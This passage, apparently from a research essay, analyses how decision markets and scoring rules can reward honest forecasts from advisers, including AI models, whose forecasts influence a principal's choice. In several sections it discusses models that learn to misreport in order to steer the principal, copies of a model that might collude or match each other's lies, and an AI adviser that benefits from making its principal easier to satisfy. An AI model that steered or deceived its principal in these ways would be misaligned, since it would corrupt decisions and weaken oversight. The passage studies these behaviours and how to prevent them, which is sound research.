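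Hanson also wants the principal to announce when the decision will be made, and to use only prices from a short period just before it. Traders then don't have to worry that the principal will learn something new later. Hanson would pay more for information just before that period, so that less of it comes out while the prices count. This would have prevented the problem in Bailey's market, where the misleading prices came before the reveal. It would not help with the board in the first example, which knew about the trouble all along, so the prices of $93 and $112 would be just as misleading a minute before the decision.

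Anders, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, made a similar point in 2015, using an imaginary US election that had no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack by North Korea. Electing either candidate would leave the chance at 2/7, but the conditional probability of an attack was 1/3 given that one candidate won and 1/4 given that the other did, because whether Kim Jong-un stayed in power affected both the election and the risk of attack. Anders expected the bias to shrink as the election approached and traders learned whether Kim had fallen. But some information appears only with the decision, such as exit polls that might reveal a shift in public opinion nobody could have priced in the day before.

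If the board promises to follow the prices, its private knowledge can no longer affect the choice. In the first example, this would bring the prices to $105 and $100, and the board would rightly dismiss the chief executive. Dynomight argues that other traders' knowledge can still cause a bias. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads, and all bets will be cancelled unless a laser scan shows that the chance is at least 50%. A contract on heads is then worth $0.60, although the coin's average chance is 40%. A market whose other traders know more than you do works like a less accurate scanner. For a coin with an average chance of 40%, Dynomight guesses that this effect would probably add less than 10 cents to what a trader will pay. The effect remaining when the market closes depends on how much the traders have learned from one another's bets by then, and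 neither side has measured that.

If a principal doesn't know when she will need to decide, Hanson suggests holding a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as an extra option. In the original coin game, a market held before the reveal would price A at $0.60, B at $0.59 and waiting at about $0.84, because waiting lets the organiser choose after learning B's type. This is sound advice if waiting does little harm. But to price "wait", traders must also forecast the principal's later decisions. If she could decide on any day of a month, up to thirty sets of markets would be needed, and most of the bets would be refunded.

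Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2026) proposes a second layer of bets. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before an election. Without oil, GDP would grow by 5% under the Democrats and 2% under the Republicans, and each party would have an even chance of winning. With oil, GDP would grow by 10% under the Democrats and 7% under the Republicans, and the Republicans would win nine times out of ten. Ordinary conditional markets would then show growth of 5.3% under the Democrats and 3.9% under the Republicans. That gap is 1.4 points, although growth would be 3 points higher under the Democrats with or without oil. The gap shrinks because a Republican victory is more likely to follow an oil strike, so the Republican average includes more of the growth from oil.

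In the second layer, traders bet on what the prices in the first markets will be the day before the election. Everyone will know about the oil by then, so the expected prices are 6.25% and 3.25%, and the gap is the correct 3 points. Exchanges can settle these bets whoever wins, because both prices will exist on that day. The same method would have valued B at $0.59 in Bailey's market, since B's closing price should be $1 if B is all heads and zero if it is all tails. But the method requires unbiased prices on the eve of the decision and, as the post acknowledges, fails if voters act on something that traders still don't know.

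### Rejecting some proposals at random

A principal who decides at random reveals nothing by her choice, so random decisions remove the bias altogether. But if she often decides this way, she defeats the purpose of asking for advice. As a compromise, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals she would otherwise have accepted. He thinks this does much less harm than sometimes adopting proposals she would have rejected. He argues that it should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, although the estimates of what happens with one might still be biased.

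The bets would also have to be conditional on the random draw, as the chief executive example shows. Suppose the boards of a thousand such companies decide to dismiss 500 chief executives, and a random draw overturns 25 of those decisions. Then 525 companies keep their chief executives, but only 25 do so because of the draw.

| | Price after a dismissal | Price if the chief executive stays |
|---|---|---|
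| No random rejection | $93 | $112 |
| Random rejection, ordinary bets | $93 | $111 |
| Random rejection, "stays" bets count only if the draw overturned a dismissal | $93 | $88 |

Ordinary bets barely change, because the 25 random cases are few compared with the other 500. If the bets on keeping the chief executive count only in those 25 cases, four-fifths of them concern companies in trouble, just like the bets on dismissal. The $5 gap between $93 and $88 is then the true effect of a dismissal at companies whose boards wanted one. The effect at other companies might differ.

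Hanson's earlier 2006 proposal did include this condition. The principal would roll two dice and, if both came up one, flip a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders' bets would count only after a double one. Dynomight suggests a similar scheme with a 20-sided die. If the die lands on any of 19 numbers, the principal does as she likes and traders get their money back.

Frequent refunds give traders little reason to bet. In the example, bets on keeping the chief executive count in only 2.5% of cases. A trader who knows that the price of $88 should be $93 would expect to earn 12.5 cents a share by buying. If the draw is a month away, the same $88 would earn about 29 cents in a savings account at 4% a year, with no research required. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, another LessWrong post, considers cancelling 99.9% of markets and deciding the rest at random. A commenter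 pointed out that this would also cut the value of a trader's knowledge by 99.9%. The principal could pay subsidies or raise the stakes, but someone would have to provide the money.

Some decisions are also unsuitable for a random draw. A board that overturns 25 worthwhile dismissals in a thousand loses an average of 12.5 cents a share per decision, which may be a fair price for good advice. But Dynomight hopes that NATO will not randomise its decision about a no-fly zone. Elections can't be random either, so Hanson has suggested bets that count only if the vote is very close, because chance may then have decided the winner. However, a close result can itself have effects, such as riots.

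### Trials and manipulation

People have also tested decision markets in practice. In a contest on Manifold, the user Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against a market. He fixed his move before each round. Traders bet on whether each possible reply would lead to the market winning the match, and the reply with the highest price became the market's move. The market won 4–3, which is little evidence of skill, because a player who chose at random would win such a match half the time.

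Crypto organisations have used the method for real decisions. MetaDAO compares what traders would pay for a token if a proposal passes and if it fails, and Optimism tried decision markets for awarding grants in 2025. A limited search found no reliable figures on how well either has worked. Even good results would need careful interpretation, because a token's price may rise after a proposal passes for reasons unrelated to the proposal. The organisations could learn more by passing or rejecting some borderline proposals at random and comparing the results.

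Traders, like a single adviser, can also try to influence the choice. Suppose option A is worth $50 but trades at $30, while B trades at its correct value of $60. A trader might buy 100 contracts on A at $30 and another 50 at $61 to lift A above B. If the principal then chooses A, the trader gains $2,000 on the first purchase and loses $550 on the second. If she doesn't, the trader gets the money back. Other traders have a reason to sell A at $61, but they too profit only if the principal wrongly chooses A.

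Hanson's 2002 slides model manipulators, who want to push the price in a particular direction. In his model, they can make prices less accurate but do not bias them on average, and they attract better-informed traders who hope to profit at their expense. If everyone knows how strongly manipulators want to move the price, they have no effect. In contrast, the newsletter article on the two-coin market cites an experiment on Manifold as evidence that manipulation is a real problem.

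*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how someone could exploit token markets by both writing proposals and trading on them. In most of its hypothetical cases, a proposal passes if the token's price given approval is at least 2% above its price given rejection. One proposer asks for $1 million for consulting that the organisation doesn't need. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. To get it passed, the proposer has to hold the first price at $1.02, overpaying by $0.04 for every token that sceptics sell. If they sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on the trades but receives the $1 million. Sceptics would have to sell 25 million tokens to wipe out the profit. If the proposal fails anyway, the proposer gets back the money spent on tokens and loses only the cost of submitting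 the proposal.

Another proposer plans to do useful work only if cheating is too expensive. The organisation will pay $300,000, and the work would cost the proposer $180,000. If sceptics sell 4 million tokens, propping up the price without doing the work would cost $120,000, so the proposer takes the payment and delivers nothing. If they sell 10 million, cheating would cost $300,000, so the proposer does the work.

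A proposer can also create decision selection bias on purpose. Suppose a marketing campaign costs $600,000. It would be worth $1.2 million if a large exchange agrees to take part, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 otherwise, so on average it loses $280,000. The proposer submits it before the exchange has answered. Traders expect the proposal to pass mainly if the answer is yes, in which case it gains $600,000, so they pay more for the token conditional on approval, and that higher price can itself get the proposal passed. According to the post, these figures overstate the effect, because the inflated price would also let the campaign pass in some cases where the exchange says no. Even so, the example weakens Hanson's argument that serious bias is rare, because the proposer exploits the bias deliberately. One of Hanson's readers had asked whether his argument assumed that nobody would do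 this.

Some tactics discourage or punish opposition. One proposer keeps the details of a $750,000 deal secret. A sceptic who sells a million tokens would make $26,000 if the deal is as bad as it looks but lose $60,000 if the secret terms are good. Even with a 60% chance that the deal is bad, the sceptic would lose $8,400 on average by selling, and so does not trade. Another proposer threatens to withdraw its services unless the organisation renews an overpriced grant. The threat lowers the token's price given rejection until the grant looks like the better option. That price correctly reflects what would happen, but the organisation would be better off with a reputation for refusing such demands.

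A reader who votes on proposals at Kleros, a crypto organisation, doubted that these tactics would work so well in practice. A developer had asked Kleros for an overpaid job that might have cost it 1 or 2% of its value. The reader would have valued the token 5 to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because approval would suggest more such payments to come. Someone replied that if approval merely reveals an existing weakness in the organisation, the extra discount is itself decision selection bias. The bias would help block a bad proposal here, but it could equally block a good one that happened to be associated with bad news.

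The post's main remedy is to have reviewers screen proposals before trading starts and reject those with vague terms, optional delivery or threats. But the reviewers would then hold much of the power that the markets were supposed to replace, since they could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's. For the marketing campaign, the post also recommends settling some markets on randomly chosen decisions.

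## Decision rules and payments that reward honest advice

The adviser falsely forecast a 20% chance of success for option A, when the true chance was 50%, so the principal chose option B, with a 25% chance. The adviser ran no risk because the forecast for A was never tested. No symmetric score removes the temptation to lie in this way as long as the principal consults one adviser and always takes the option with the best forecast. To remove it, she has to change how she chooses, what she pays for or how many advisers she asks.

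### Choosing by lot

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, have the principal choose by lot. The odds can strongly favour the option with the better forecast, but every option must have some chance. When she sees the outcome, she divides the adviser's Brier score by the chance she gave to the option she took:

Weighted score = (p − y)² / chance of taking that option

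Suppose she takes A with probability φ and B with probability 1 − φ. Let L_A be the Brier score the adviser expects if she takes A, and L_B the score it expects if she takes B. The expected weighted score is

φ × L_A/φ + (1 − φ) × L_B/(1 − φ) = L_A + L_B

The chances cancel, so although the adviser can still shift φ by changing its forecasts, that shift no longer affects its expected score. It can improve its expected score only by making L_A and L_B as small as possible, which it does by stating what it believes.

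In the example, an honest adviser expects a penalty of 0.25 for A and 0.1875 for B, a total of 0.4375. An adviser who puts A at 20% expects 0.34 for A, which raises the total to 0.5275. The difference of 0.09 is the squared error of the false forecast, which now counts in full however rarely the principal takes A. The weighted score also works for the mayor who preferred a tram line. Exaggerating the tram's chances from 10% to 30% would raise her adviser's total penalty from 0.34 to 0.38.

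Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that the adviser only has to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen, and does not need to know the odds. This matters when several advisers revise a forecast in turn, because only the last one can work out what the odds will be.

A different formula would not avoid the division. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) derive the form that every proper score must take when forecasts guide a choice. The score is the sum of two amounts. The first depends only on the forecasts, while the second depends on the chosen option and its outcome and is divided by the chance of choosing that option. If an option has no chance of being chosen, the formula can assign it any score, since that score will never apply. A principal who dislikes the large multipliers that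 small chances produce can therefore shrink them only by giving the adviser less reason to be accurate about the options she rarely takes.

### What the lottery costs

If the principal randomly takes the worse-looking option, B, 2% of the time, she multiplies its score by 50 when she does. With honest advice, she loses an average of half a percentage point of success per decision, because 2% of the time she gets B's 25% chance instead of A's 50%. That loss seems small in return for honest forecasts, but it is an average over many draws, and she has to follow every draw, including those that select B.

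Some random draws would be very hard to follow. In Hudson's intensive care example, extra care cuts a patient's chance of dying from 90% to 20%. If a unit randomly withheld that care from 2% of patients to keep its adviser honest about the option staff already believe is worse, it would cause 1.4 additional deaths per hundred patients. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking very bad options at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

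An adviser who doubts the principal's commitment once again has a reason to lie. Suppose she announces a 2% chance of choosing the worse-looking option but secretly overrules more than half of the draws that select it. An adviser who knows this does better by forecasting just below 25% for A, so that B looks better. The multiplier of 50 is then too small, because she tests the false forecast less than half as often as she claims.

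The large multiplier also makes the scores erratic. With a 2% lottery, an honest adviser usually scores 0.26, but scores 28 in the one case in 200 when the principal takes B and it succeeds. The table compares the honest adviser with the one who puts A at 20%. It shows how many decisions the principal would need under each adviser before the gap between their average scores reached twice its standard error.

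| Chance of taking the worse-looking option | Multiplier on its score | Successes given up per 100 decisions with honest advice | Decisions needed under each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 0.5 | 6,900 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 | 1,270 |
| 50% | 2 | 12.5 | 195 |

So the lottery can give an adviser the right incentive long before it gives the principal a useful track record. But the incentive depends on the adviser caring only about the average score. A human consultant who earns a steady fee 199 times and then faces a ruinous penalty for an honest forecast may reasonably decline the job. For AI systems, Hudson objects that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

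Wang and Pfeiffer change who bears this risk by turning the scores into contracts. If the principal takes B 2% of the time, a contract on B pays $50 when she takes B and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives B a 25% chance of success would pay 25 cents for it, since 0.02 × 0.25 × $50 = $0.25. The trader can lose no more than the purchase price, but the organiser may owe $50 on a contract it sold for 25 cents. Because traders can buy as many contracts as they like, no deposit fixed in advance is sure to cover what the organiser owes. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that insurers could take on part of the risk.

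Unlike bets in an ordinary decision market, these contracts are never refunded. Dividing the payment by the probability of the choice also removes decision selection bias, provided the principal chooses by lot and discloses the probabilities she used. Suppose the board in the chief executive example drew lots, with an 80% chance of dismissal if the company was in trouble and a 20% chance if it was sound. A contract that paid the share's value divided by the probability used after a dismissal, and nothing otherwise, would be worth $105, the true average, instead of the misleading $93. But the board would have to let chance decide every case, including those where it felt sure.

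### Simulated advisers with and without a lottery

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the lottery on simple computer agents. The principal had to choose between two urns, each containing either two-thirds or one-third red balls, and wanted one with two-thirds. The agents drew balls and took turns revising the forecasts for both urns. Each earned a logarithmic score for improving on the previous forecast. The principal picked the better-looking urn 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, and the simulation divided the scores by these chances.

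The agents learned to report almost exactly the probabilities that followed from the balls they had drawn. Groups of three to fifteen agents who each saw one ball did about as well as a single agent who saw them all. As expected, the principal succeeded less often than she would have by always picking the better-looking urn, because the lottery sometimes chose the other one.

Without the lottery, a lone agent still learned to be honest in most runs. In the others, it learned to understate the other urn's chances after drawing a red ball from one urn. It could improve on the earlier forecast only for the urn it had drawn from, so it earned more when the principal picked that urn. It did not learn to do this after drawing a blue ball, which made its own urn look worse. It would then have had to understate the other urn's chances by much more to change the principal's choice, and smaller lies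 only lowered its score. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that strategic misreporting is hard to learn through small adjustments.

With three agents and no lottery, the first agent overstated both urns' chances and the next two corrected its forecasts. The final forecasts were about as accurate as with the lottery, but the first agent received most of the reward. The principal lost little here by always choosing the option that looked better. However, the agents were very simple, with twelve adjustable numbers each. An adviser able to plan a large misreport could make it directly, without finding it by small steps.

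### When the same decision comes up many times

A hospital that treats many similar patients can estimate an adviser's error directly. Boeken and colleagues extend their two-outcome estimate, (p − y₁)(p − y₂), to any number of trials and any number of options. Suppose the principal takes an option n times under the same forecast p, and it succeeds in a share s of those trials. The estimated squared error is

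(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed success rate. The second subtracts the amount that chance alone would add on average. If the principal takes A ten times and it succeeds five times, a forecast of 20% has an estimated error of 0.09 − 0.028 = 0.062. If it succeeds six times, an honest forecast of 50% has an estimated error of 0.01 − 0.027 = −0.017. Individual estimates can be negative, but their average is the true squared error.

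The adviser's score is the average of these estimates over all trials, so an option that the principal takes more often counts for more. An honest adviser expects a score of zero whichever option the principal takes, so it gains nothing by steering her from A to B or by exaggerating the chances of the option she takes.

Unlike a weighted score, this method does not require the principal to know her own odds. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether she could estimate the weights for a weighted score without bias. If she always takes the option with the best forecast, however, the adviser who puts A at 20% also expects a score of zero, because its forecast for B is exact and she never tries A. Lying no longer changes its expected score. If she takes the worse-looking option 10% of the time, the lie worsens the adviser's expected score by 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009.

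She also needs at least two trials of each option. With a 2% lottery and a hundred decisions, there is a 40% chance that she will take the worse-looking option fewer than twice and be unable to calculate the score. The forecasts must also stay the same throughout, and the cases must be alike. A hospital or an online shop may be able to meet these conditions, but a mayor would have trouble finding even two comparable congestion charges.

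### A share of the results

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the principal pay the adviser in proportion to how well things turn out for her. If she pays one point for a success, the adviser expects 0.5 points when she takes A and 0.25 when she takes B. Putting A's chance of success at 20% would lead her to take B, which would halve the adviser's expected pay. She does not have to choose at random, and she can ask for a recommendation without any probabilities. Chen and colleagues discuss such recommendations alongside forecasts in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*.

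If she does want probabilities, the payment gives the adviser no reason to get them right. The adviser could put A's chance of success at 50% or 90% and earn the same, since she would take A either way. A false 90% could still harm her, for example if she borrowed money because she expected A to succeed.

Boeken and colleagues correct this by adding a reward for accuracy that is too small to affect the choice. The adviser's reward becomes

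Reward = value of the result + w × accuracy of the forecast for the option taken

Both the value and the accuracy lie between 0 and 1. Here a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score. The table gives the adviser's expected reward for different weights w.

| Adviser's forecasts | Option taken | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 25% (honest) | A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 4.25 |
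| A 90%, B 25% | A | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3.45 |
| A 20%, B 25% | B | 0.25 | 0.41 | 4.31 |

With a weight of 0.2 on accuracy, an adviser earns more by being honest than by exaggerating A's chances or steering the principal to B. With a weight of 5, accuracy counts for so much more than success that the adviser again earns more by steering than by being honest.

Boeken and colleagues prove that the method works if the principal knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than w. She does not need to know this if she cares only about success or failure and uses the Brier score, because any weight w up to 1 is then safe. With w = 1, an honest adviser expects a reward of 1 + q² if the option taken succeeds with probability q, and this reward increases with q.

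The gap matters when there are more than two possible results. Suppose one option has an even chance of being worth 1 or 0, while another is certain to be worth 0.49. The first is slightly better for the principal because it is worth 0.50 on average. But with a weight of 0.2, the adviser would expect a reward of 0.65 if the principal took the first option and 0.69 if the principal took the second, because a certain result is perfectly predictable. The principal would have to reduce the weight below 0.04 for the adviser to expect a higher reward from the better option. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal could assume a large gap for risky decisions with a large potential reward, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign.

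The adviser still gains nothing from accurately forecasting an option the principal rejects, as long as errors in that forecast do not change her choice. The principal also has to put a value on every result that matters to her. If a mayor pays only for faster traffic, her adviser has a reason to recommend a scheme that speeds up traffic by sending it past a school. Hudson notes that the method can fail if the results change what the principal values or her ability to report the outcome honestly. For example, an AI adviser paid according to her satisfaction would benefit from options that made her easier to satisfy.

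A principal can separate some of these problems by using two advisers. She pays the first a share of the results for recommending an option. After committing to that option, she asks the second how likely it is to succeed and evaluates the forecast with a Brier score. This is enough to keep the second adviser honest, even if the two advisers know different things, because the forecast cannot affect her choice. However, the forecast comes too late to correct a bad recommendation, and nobody forecasts the rejected options.

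### An adviser with a stake in the decision

So far the adviser has cared only about its score or pay, but many real advisers also care what the principal decides. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster she consults is related to the hall's owner and benefits if she rents it.

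Suppose she rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%. The forecaster believes it is 30% and values the rental as much as a 0.1 reduction in the Brier score. An honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.21. A forecast of 40% raises this to 0.22, but the benefit from the rental reduces the forecaster's overall loss to 0.12. A forecaster with this stake would report 40% whenever they believed the chance was between about 8% and 40%.

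Boutilier proposes subtracting the private benefit from the forecaster's pay. If the mayor adds 0.1 to the Brier score whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster gains nothing from the rental and does best by stating 30%. Boutilier proves that every proper scheme for such an adviser combines a proper score with such a deduction.

The mayor may not know how large the benefit is. If she believes it lies between 0.07 and 0.10 and deducts only 0.07, the forecaster still has 0.03 to gain and will lie when the true belief is between about 23% and 40%. Boutilier shows that the temptation is at most the mayor's uncertainty if she estimates every benefit the same way, such as by always using the bottom of the range, and at most twice her uncertainty otherwise. The remaining lies do limited damage because they occur near the threshold, where she is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall.

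Keeping the threshold secret would reduce the temptation but not remove it, because the forecaster could still guess the threshold. The deduction works whether or not the forecaster knows it. The mayor can promise to deduct the benefit of whatever she decides and reveal her decision afterwards.

The forecaster might also refuse to answer, hoping the mayor would rent the hall anyway. To prevent this, the mayor would have to make honest participation worth at least as much to the forecaster as the forecaster's favourite decision, which is expensive if their interests clash. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to consult people who want the same result, who have little at stake or who have to answer, such as employees.

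If the private interest is a bribe, the principal can also counter it by paying more for accuracy. Wüthrich, York and Parkes show that with a large enough budget she can make bribery too expensive for a rational third party. Moving a forecast from an honest 30% to 40% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. If she pays $1,000 per Brier point, the hall's owner would have to offer the forecaster only $10 to offset the expected loss. At $1 million per point, the owner would have to offer $10,000.

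Boutilier's model assumes that the mayor sees whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony. It doesn't cover options whose outcomes she sees only if she takes them, but she could combine the deduction with a method that covers them. In the choice between A and B with a 2% lottery, the adviser would lose 0.0625 Brier points by putting A just below 25%, and this would raise the chance that she takes B from 2% to 98%. Lying would therefore benefit the adviser if he privately gained more than about 0.065 Brier points from B. If the mayor knew the size of that gain and deducted it whenever she took B, the adviser would again do best to be honest.

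### Two advisers scored against each other

Hudson's repair lets the principal always take the option she likes best, without putting a value on every result. It requires at least two advisers, each of whom makes a forecast for every option. When the outcome arrives, each adviser's score is

Relative score = own Brier score − average Brier score of the other advisers

A lower relative score is still better. The relative scores always add up to zero, so one adviser can gain only if another loses. Hudson's general version replaces the Brier score with any symmetric, strictly proper score and lets the principal add a constant payment.

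Suppose one adviser lies and puts A at 20%, the other honestly puts it at 50%, and both put B at 25%. The principal uses the more optimistic forecast for each option, so she takes A. The first adviser has an expected Brier score of 0.34 and the second 0.25. The first therefore loses 0.09 to the second, whereas an adviser working alone would have gained 0.0625 from the same lie. With two advisers, an option that is easier to predict lowers both Brier scores by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change.

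Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where no adviser could score better by changing only their own forecasts, the principal takes the best option and every adviser forecasts it honestly. Each adviser's expected relative score in equilibrium is zero. If an adviser exaggerates a poor option so much that the principal takes it, another adviser can gain from that error by giving the option's true probability without changing the principal's choice. If an adviser understates the best option, another can gain by giving its true probability, which leads the principal to take it. Either gain would raise an adviser's expected score above zero, so forecasts with either kind of lie can't be an equilibrium.

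The optimistic rule matters most in large groups. If the principal averages the forecasts instead, the proof still works for two advisers, but a larger group can get stuck on a wrong forecast. Suppose six advisers all put A at 0% and B at 25%. If one of them switched to 100% for A and 0% for B, A's average would rise only to 17%, while B's would be 21%. The principal would still take B, so no adviser would gain by telling the truth about A. Under the optimistic rule, one adviser could get A chosen by putting it at 50%. But honest advisers make mistakes, so a principal who always follows the highest forecast will often follow an overestimate.

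Advisers still have little reason to be accurate about the options the principal rejects, though an extreme lie can be risky. Suppose one adviser puts B at 0%. The other could put B at 51%, which would make the principal choose B, and hope to win by being less wrong. If B's true chance is 25%, the second adviser would do slightly worse than the first on average under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score it would do better, because the first adviser's expected loss would be infinite.

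Hudson considers a principal who always takes an option that the advisers disagree about, if there is one. If every adviser knows the true probabilities, this rule gives them a strict incentive to be honest about every option. But if the forecasts contain even small errors, the advisers will disagree about everything, and the principal's choice will be unrelated to what she wants. A more practical rule is to choose at random among only the options she would be willing to take. With two or more advisers, this rewards honesty about all of those options. She also never has to take an option she considers disastrous, so the intensive care unit would not have to withhold care that it expected to save a patient.

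Scoring advisers against each other also helps with long lists of options. The principal can split the list in half, ask what would happen if she chose from each half, keep the better half and repeat. Hudson proves that the advisers stay honest throughout, even though early forecasts affect later ones. A mayor with twenty combinations of price, area and opening hours would need at most five comparisons. She could also ask an adviser which combination she will end up choosing, then compare that one with all the rest in a single step.

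Hudson also proves that if a symmetric score and decision rule always lead the principal to her preferred option and strictly reward accuracy about it, the scores must add up to a constant. An AI developer is therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident. For instance, scoring two models separately and adding up the results would leave each with the same reason to steer as a model working alone. The proof does not rule out payment by results, which isn't symmetric, or the lottery, under which the principal sometimes takes a worse option.

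### Training networks to compete

Hudson compared the small neural networks that had learned to steer a simulated principal with networks trained on relative scores. In one version, a network competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two different forecasts, and trained each against the other.

A network can learn by competing against an exact copy of itself, even though identical forecasts always tie. The training procedure held the copy's forecast fixed while it adjusted the network, so any small improvement in accuracy put the network ahead of the copy. Changing the principal's choice brought no gain because it affected both Brier scores equally.

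Both kinds of competition kept the networks from learning to steer. Their accuracy improved across all the actions, not just the ones the principal chose, and her results kept improving. For networks that had already learned to steer, competing against an exact copy worked only about as well as blocking optimisation through the principal's choice, because the two procedures adjust a network in nearly the same way. Competition between two different forecasts reduced steering faster and further. Hudson suspects this was because the principal tried a wider range of actions during training.

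The results held up when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, trained with more than two forecasts or began with historical data. The principal chose partly at random, which gave the networks more practice at forecasting unpopular actions than a principal with a fixed rule would. All of the tests used an artificial world with eight possible outcomes, and Hudson says the next step is to try more realistic environments.

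### Advisers with different knowledge or a common interest

Hudson's proofs assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities. When advisers know different things, an adviser can gain by steering the principal towards the option it knows more about than its rival does.

Suppose both advisers know that A has a 50% chance of success. The first also knows that B has a 45% chance, while the second thinks B is equally likely to have a 5% or a 45% chance and honestly reports the average, 25%. If both are honest, the principal takes A and neither adviser gains. But if the first adviser puts B at 51%, the principal takes B, the worse option. Measured against the true 45% chance, the first adviser's squared error is 0.0036 and the second's is 0.04, so the first wins by about 0.036. The second could protect itself by reporting 45% for B instead of the 25% it believes, reasoning that its forecast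 for B will count only if the first adviser knows B's chance is 45%.

Collusion is less of a problem if the advisers care only about their scores, because their relative scores always add up to zero and there is no joint gain to share. But if both also want the principal to take B, they can agree to put A just below 25%. Their forecasts match, so neither loses any points. The agreement will hold if B is worth more than 0.0625 Brier points to each of them, which is what one of them could gain by telling the truth about A instead. Two consultants from the same industry might easily have a common interest of that size.

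One way to get two AI advisers with the same knowledge is to run the same model twice, and Hudson considers the assumption of shared information less worrying in that case. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly believe that A has a 20% chance, they both say so, the principal takes B, and each scores zero. Competition corrects an error only if one adviser sees what the other has missed, and the principal couldn't tell from a long record of zeros whether both copies were excellent or both were wrong.

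Copies could also weaken the incentive. The proof assumes that each adviser can treat the other's forecast as fixed. A model that expected its copy to reason the same way might conclude that the copy would match any lie it told, leaving its relative score at zero. It would then have no reason to prefer the truth, and any preference for a particular decision could determine its answer. Hudson's networks were too simple to reason about their opponents, and training held the opponent's forecast fixed, so the experiment provides no evidence about how a more capable model would behave. Models from different companies would be less likely to make identical mistakes or tell matching lies, but more likely to know different things.

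The table sets out what each method requires of the principal and which errors it leaves without a penalty.

| Method | What the principal must do or know | What remains unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Choice by lot, with the score divided by the option's chance | Know the exact odds and obey the draw, even when it picks an option she thinks is bad | Most individual forecasts for rarely taken options, though the average score accounts for them |
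| Estimated error over repeated decisions | Face the same decision many times under the same forecasts, with at least two trials of each option | Forecasts for options she never takes |
| Share of the results | Put a value on every result | All stated probabilities, unless an error changes her choice |
| Share of the results plus a reward for accuracy | Put a value on every result and, unless she cares only about success or failure, know how far apart the options are | Forecasts for rejected options |
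| Deduction for the adviser's own stake | Know what the adviser gains from each decision and see the outcome whatever she decides | Forecasts of what each decision would cause |
| Two advisers with relative scores | Find advisers who know the same things and have no common interest in her choice | Most errors about rejected options, and any error that both advisers make |

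## Judging a forecast when nothing will settle it

The repairs in the last section leave many forecasts about rejected options unscored. A principal who wants to judge those forecasts has to compare them with something other than the outcome. The earlier choice between options A and B is a hard test for any such comparison. The adviser said A had a 20% chance of success when the chance was actually 50%, and the principal took B and never found out about the error.

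### Forecasts that contradict each other

An adviser who gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 50% chance has made a mistake whatever happens, because the two must add up to 100%. Anyone who sold the adviser a $1 bet on each at those prices would collect $1.20 and pay out $1. A set of bets like this, which makes a profit whatever happens, is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts obey the laws of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A principal can therefore check forecasts for this kind of mistake even if they will never resolve.

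A failed test can also help her improve the forecasts. If she lowers both numbers by 10 points, to 60% and 40%, their combined Brier score falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats an AI model's forecasts as prices offered by an automated market maker, and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For an event with forecast p whose opposite has forecast r, the profit in dollars works out as

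Guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

The model fails a check if the profit is at least one cent. Forecasts of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%, only just fail. Forecasts of 2% and 94% also fail, even though they add up to 96%, because the measure is stricter near 0% and 100%.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a share price would move by various amounts. One model gave a small fall a 40% chance, a small rise 38%, and a small move in either direction 82%. A trader could bet on the first two and against the third, and gain about 1.1 cents per dollar staked whatever the price did. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against the most coherent model to 20 cents against the least coherent. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216.

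The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some may have seen the share prices in training. Questions that linked two companies or several days produced larger contradictions. Irrelevant details in a question could make the contradictions ten times as large, so an adviser may pass or fail a coherence test depending on how the principal phrases her questions.

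A coherent forecast can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. The adviser who puts A at 20% likewise passes the simplest coherence check by giving failure an 80% chance.

The principal can make lying harder by asking for more detail. Suppose A has an even chance of going over budget, and would succeed 30% of the time if it did and 70% of the time if it didn't. These figures imply a 50% chance of success overall, so an adviser that reports them honestly but puts the overall chance at 20% contradicts itself. But it can make its answers consistent by changing the 30% and 70% to 10% and 30%. An adviser that honestly believes a false account of A will also be consistent, because all its answers follow from that account. The check is more useful if part of the account can be tested whether or not the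 principal chooses A. If the adviser blames A's poor chances on a coming rise in steel prices, the principal can watch the price of steel.

### Scoring advisers on agreement

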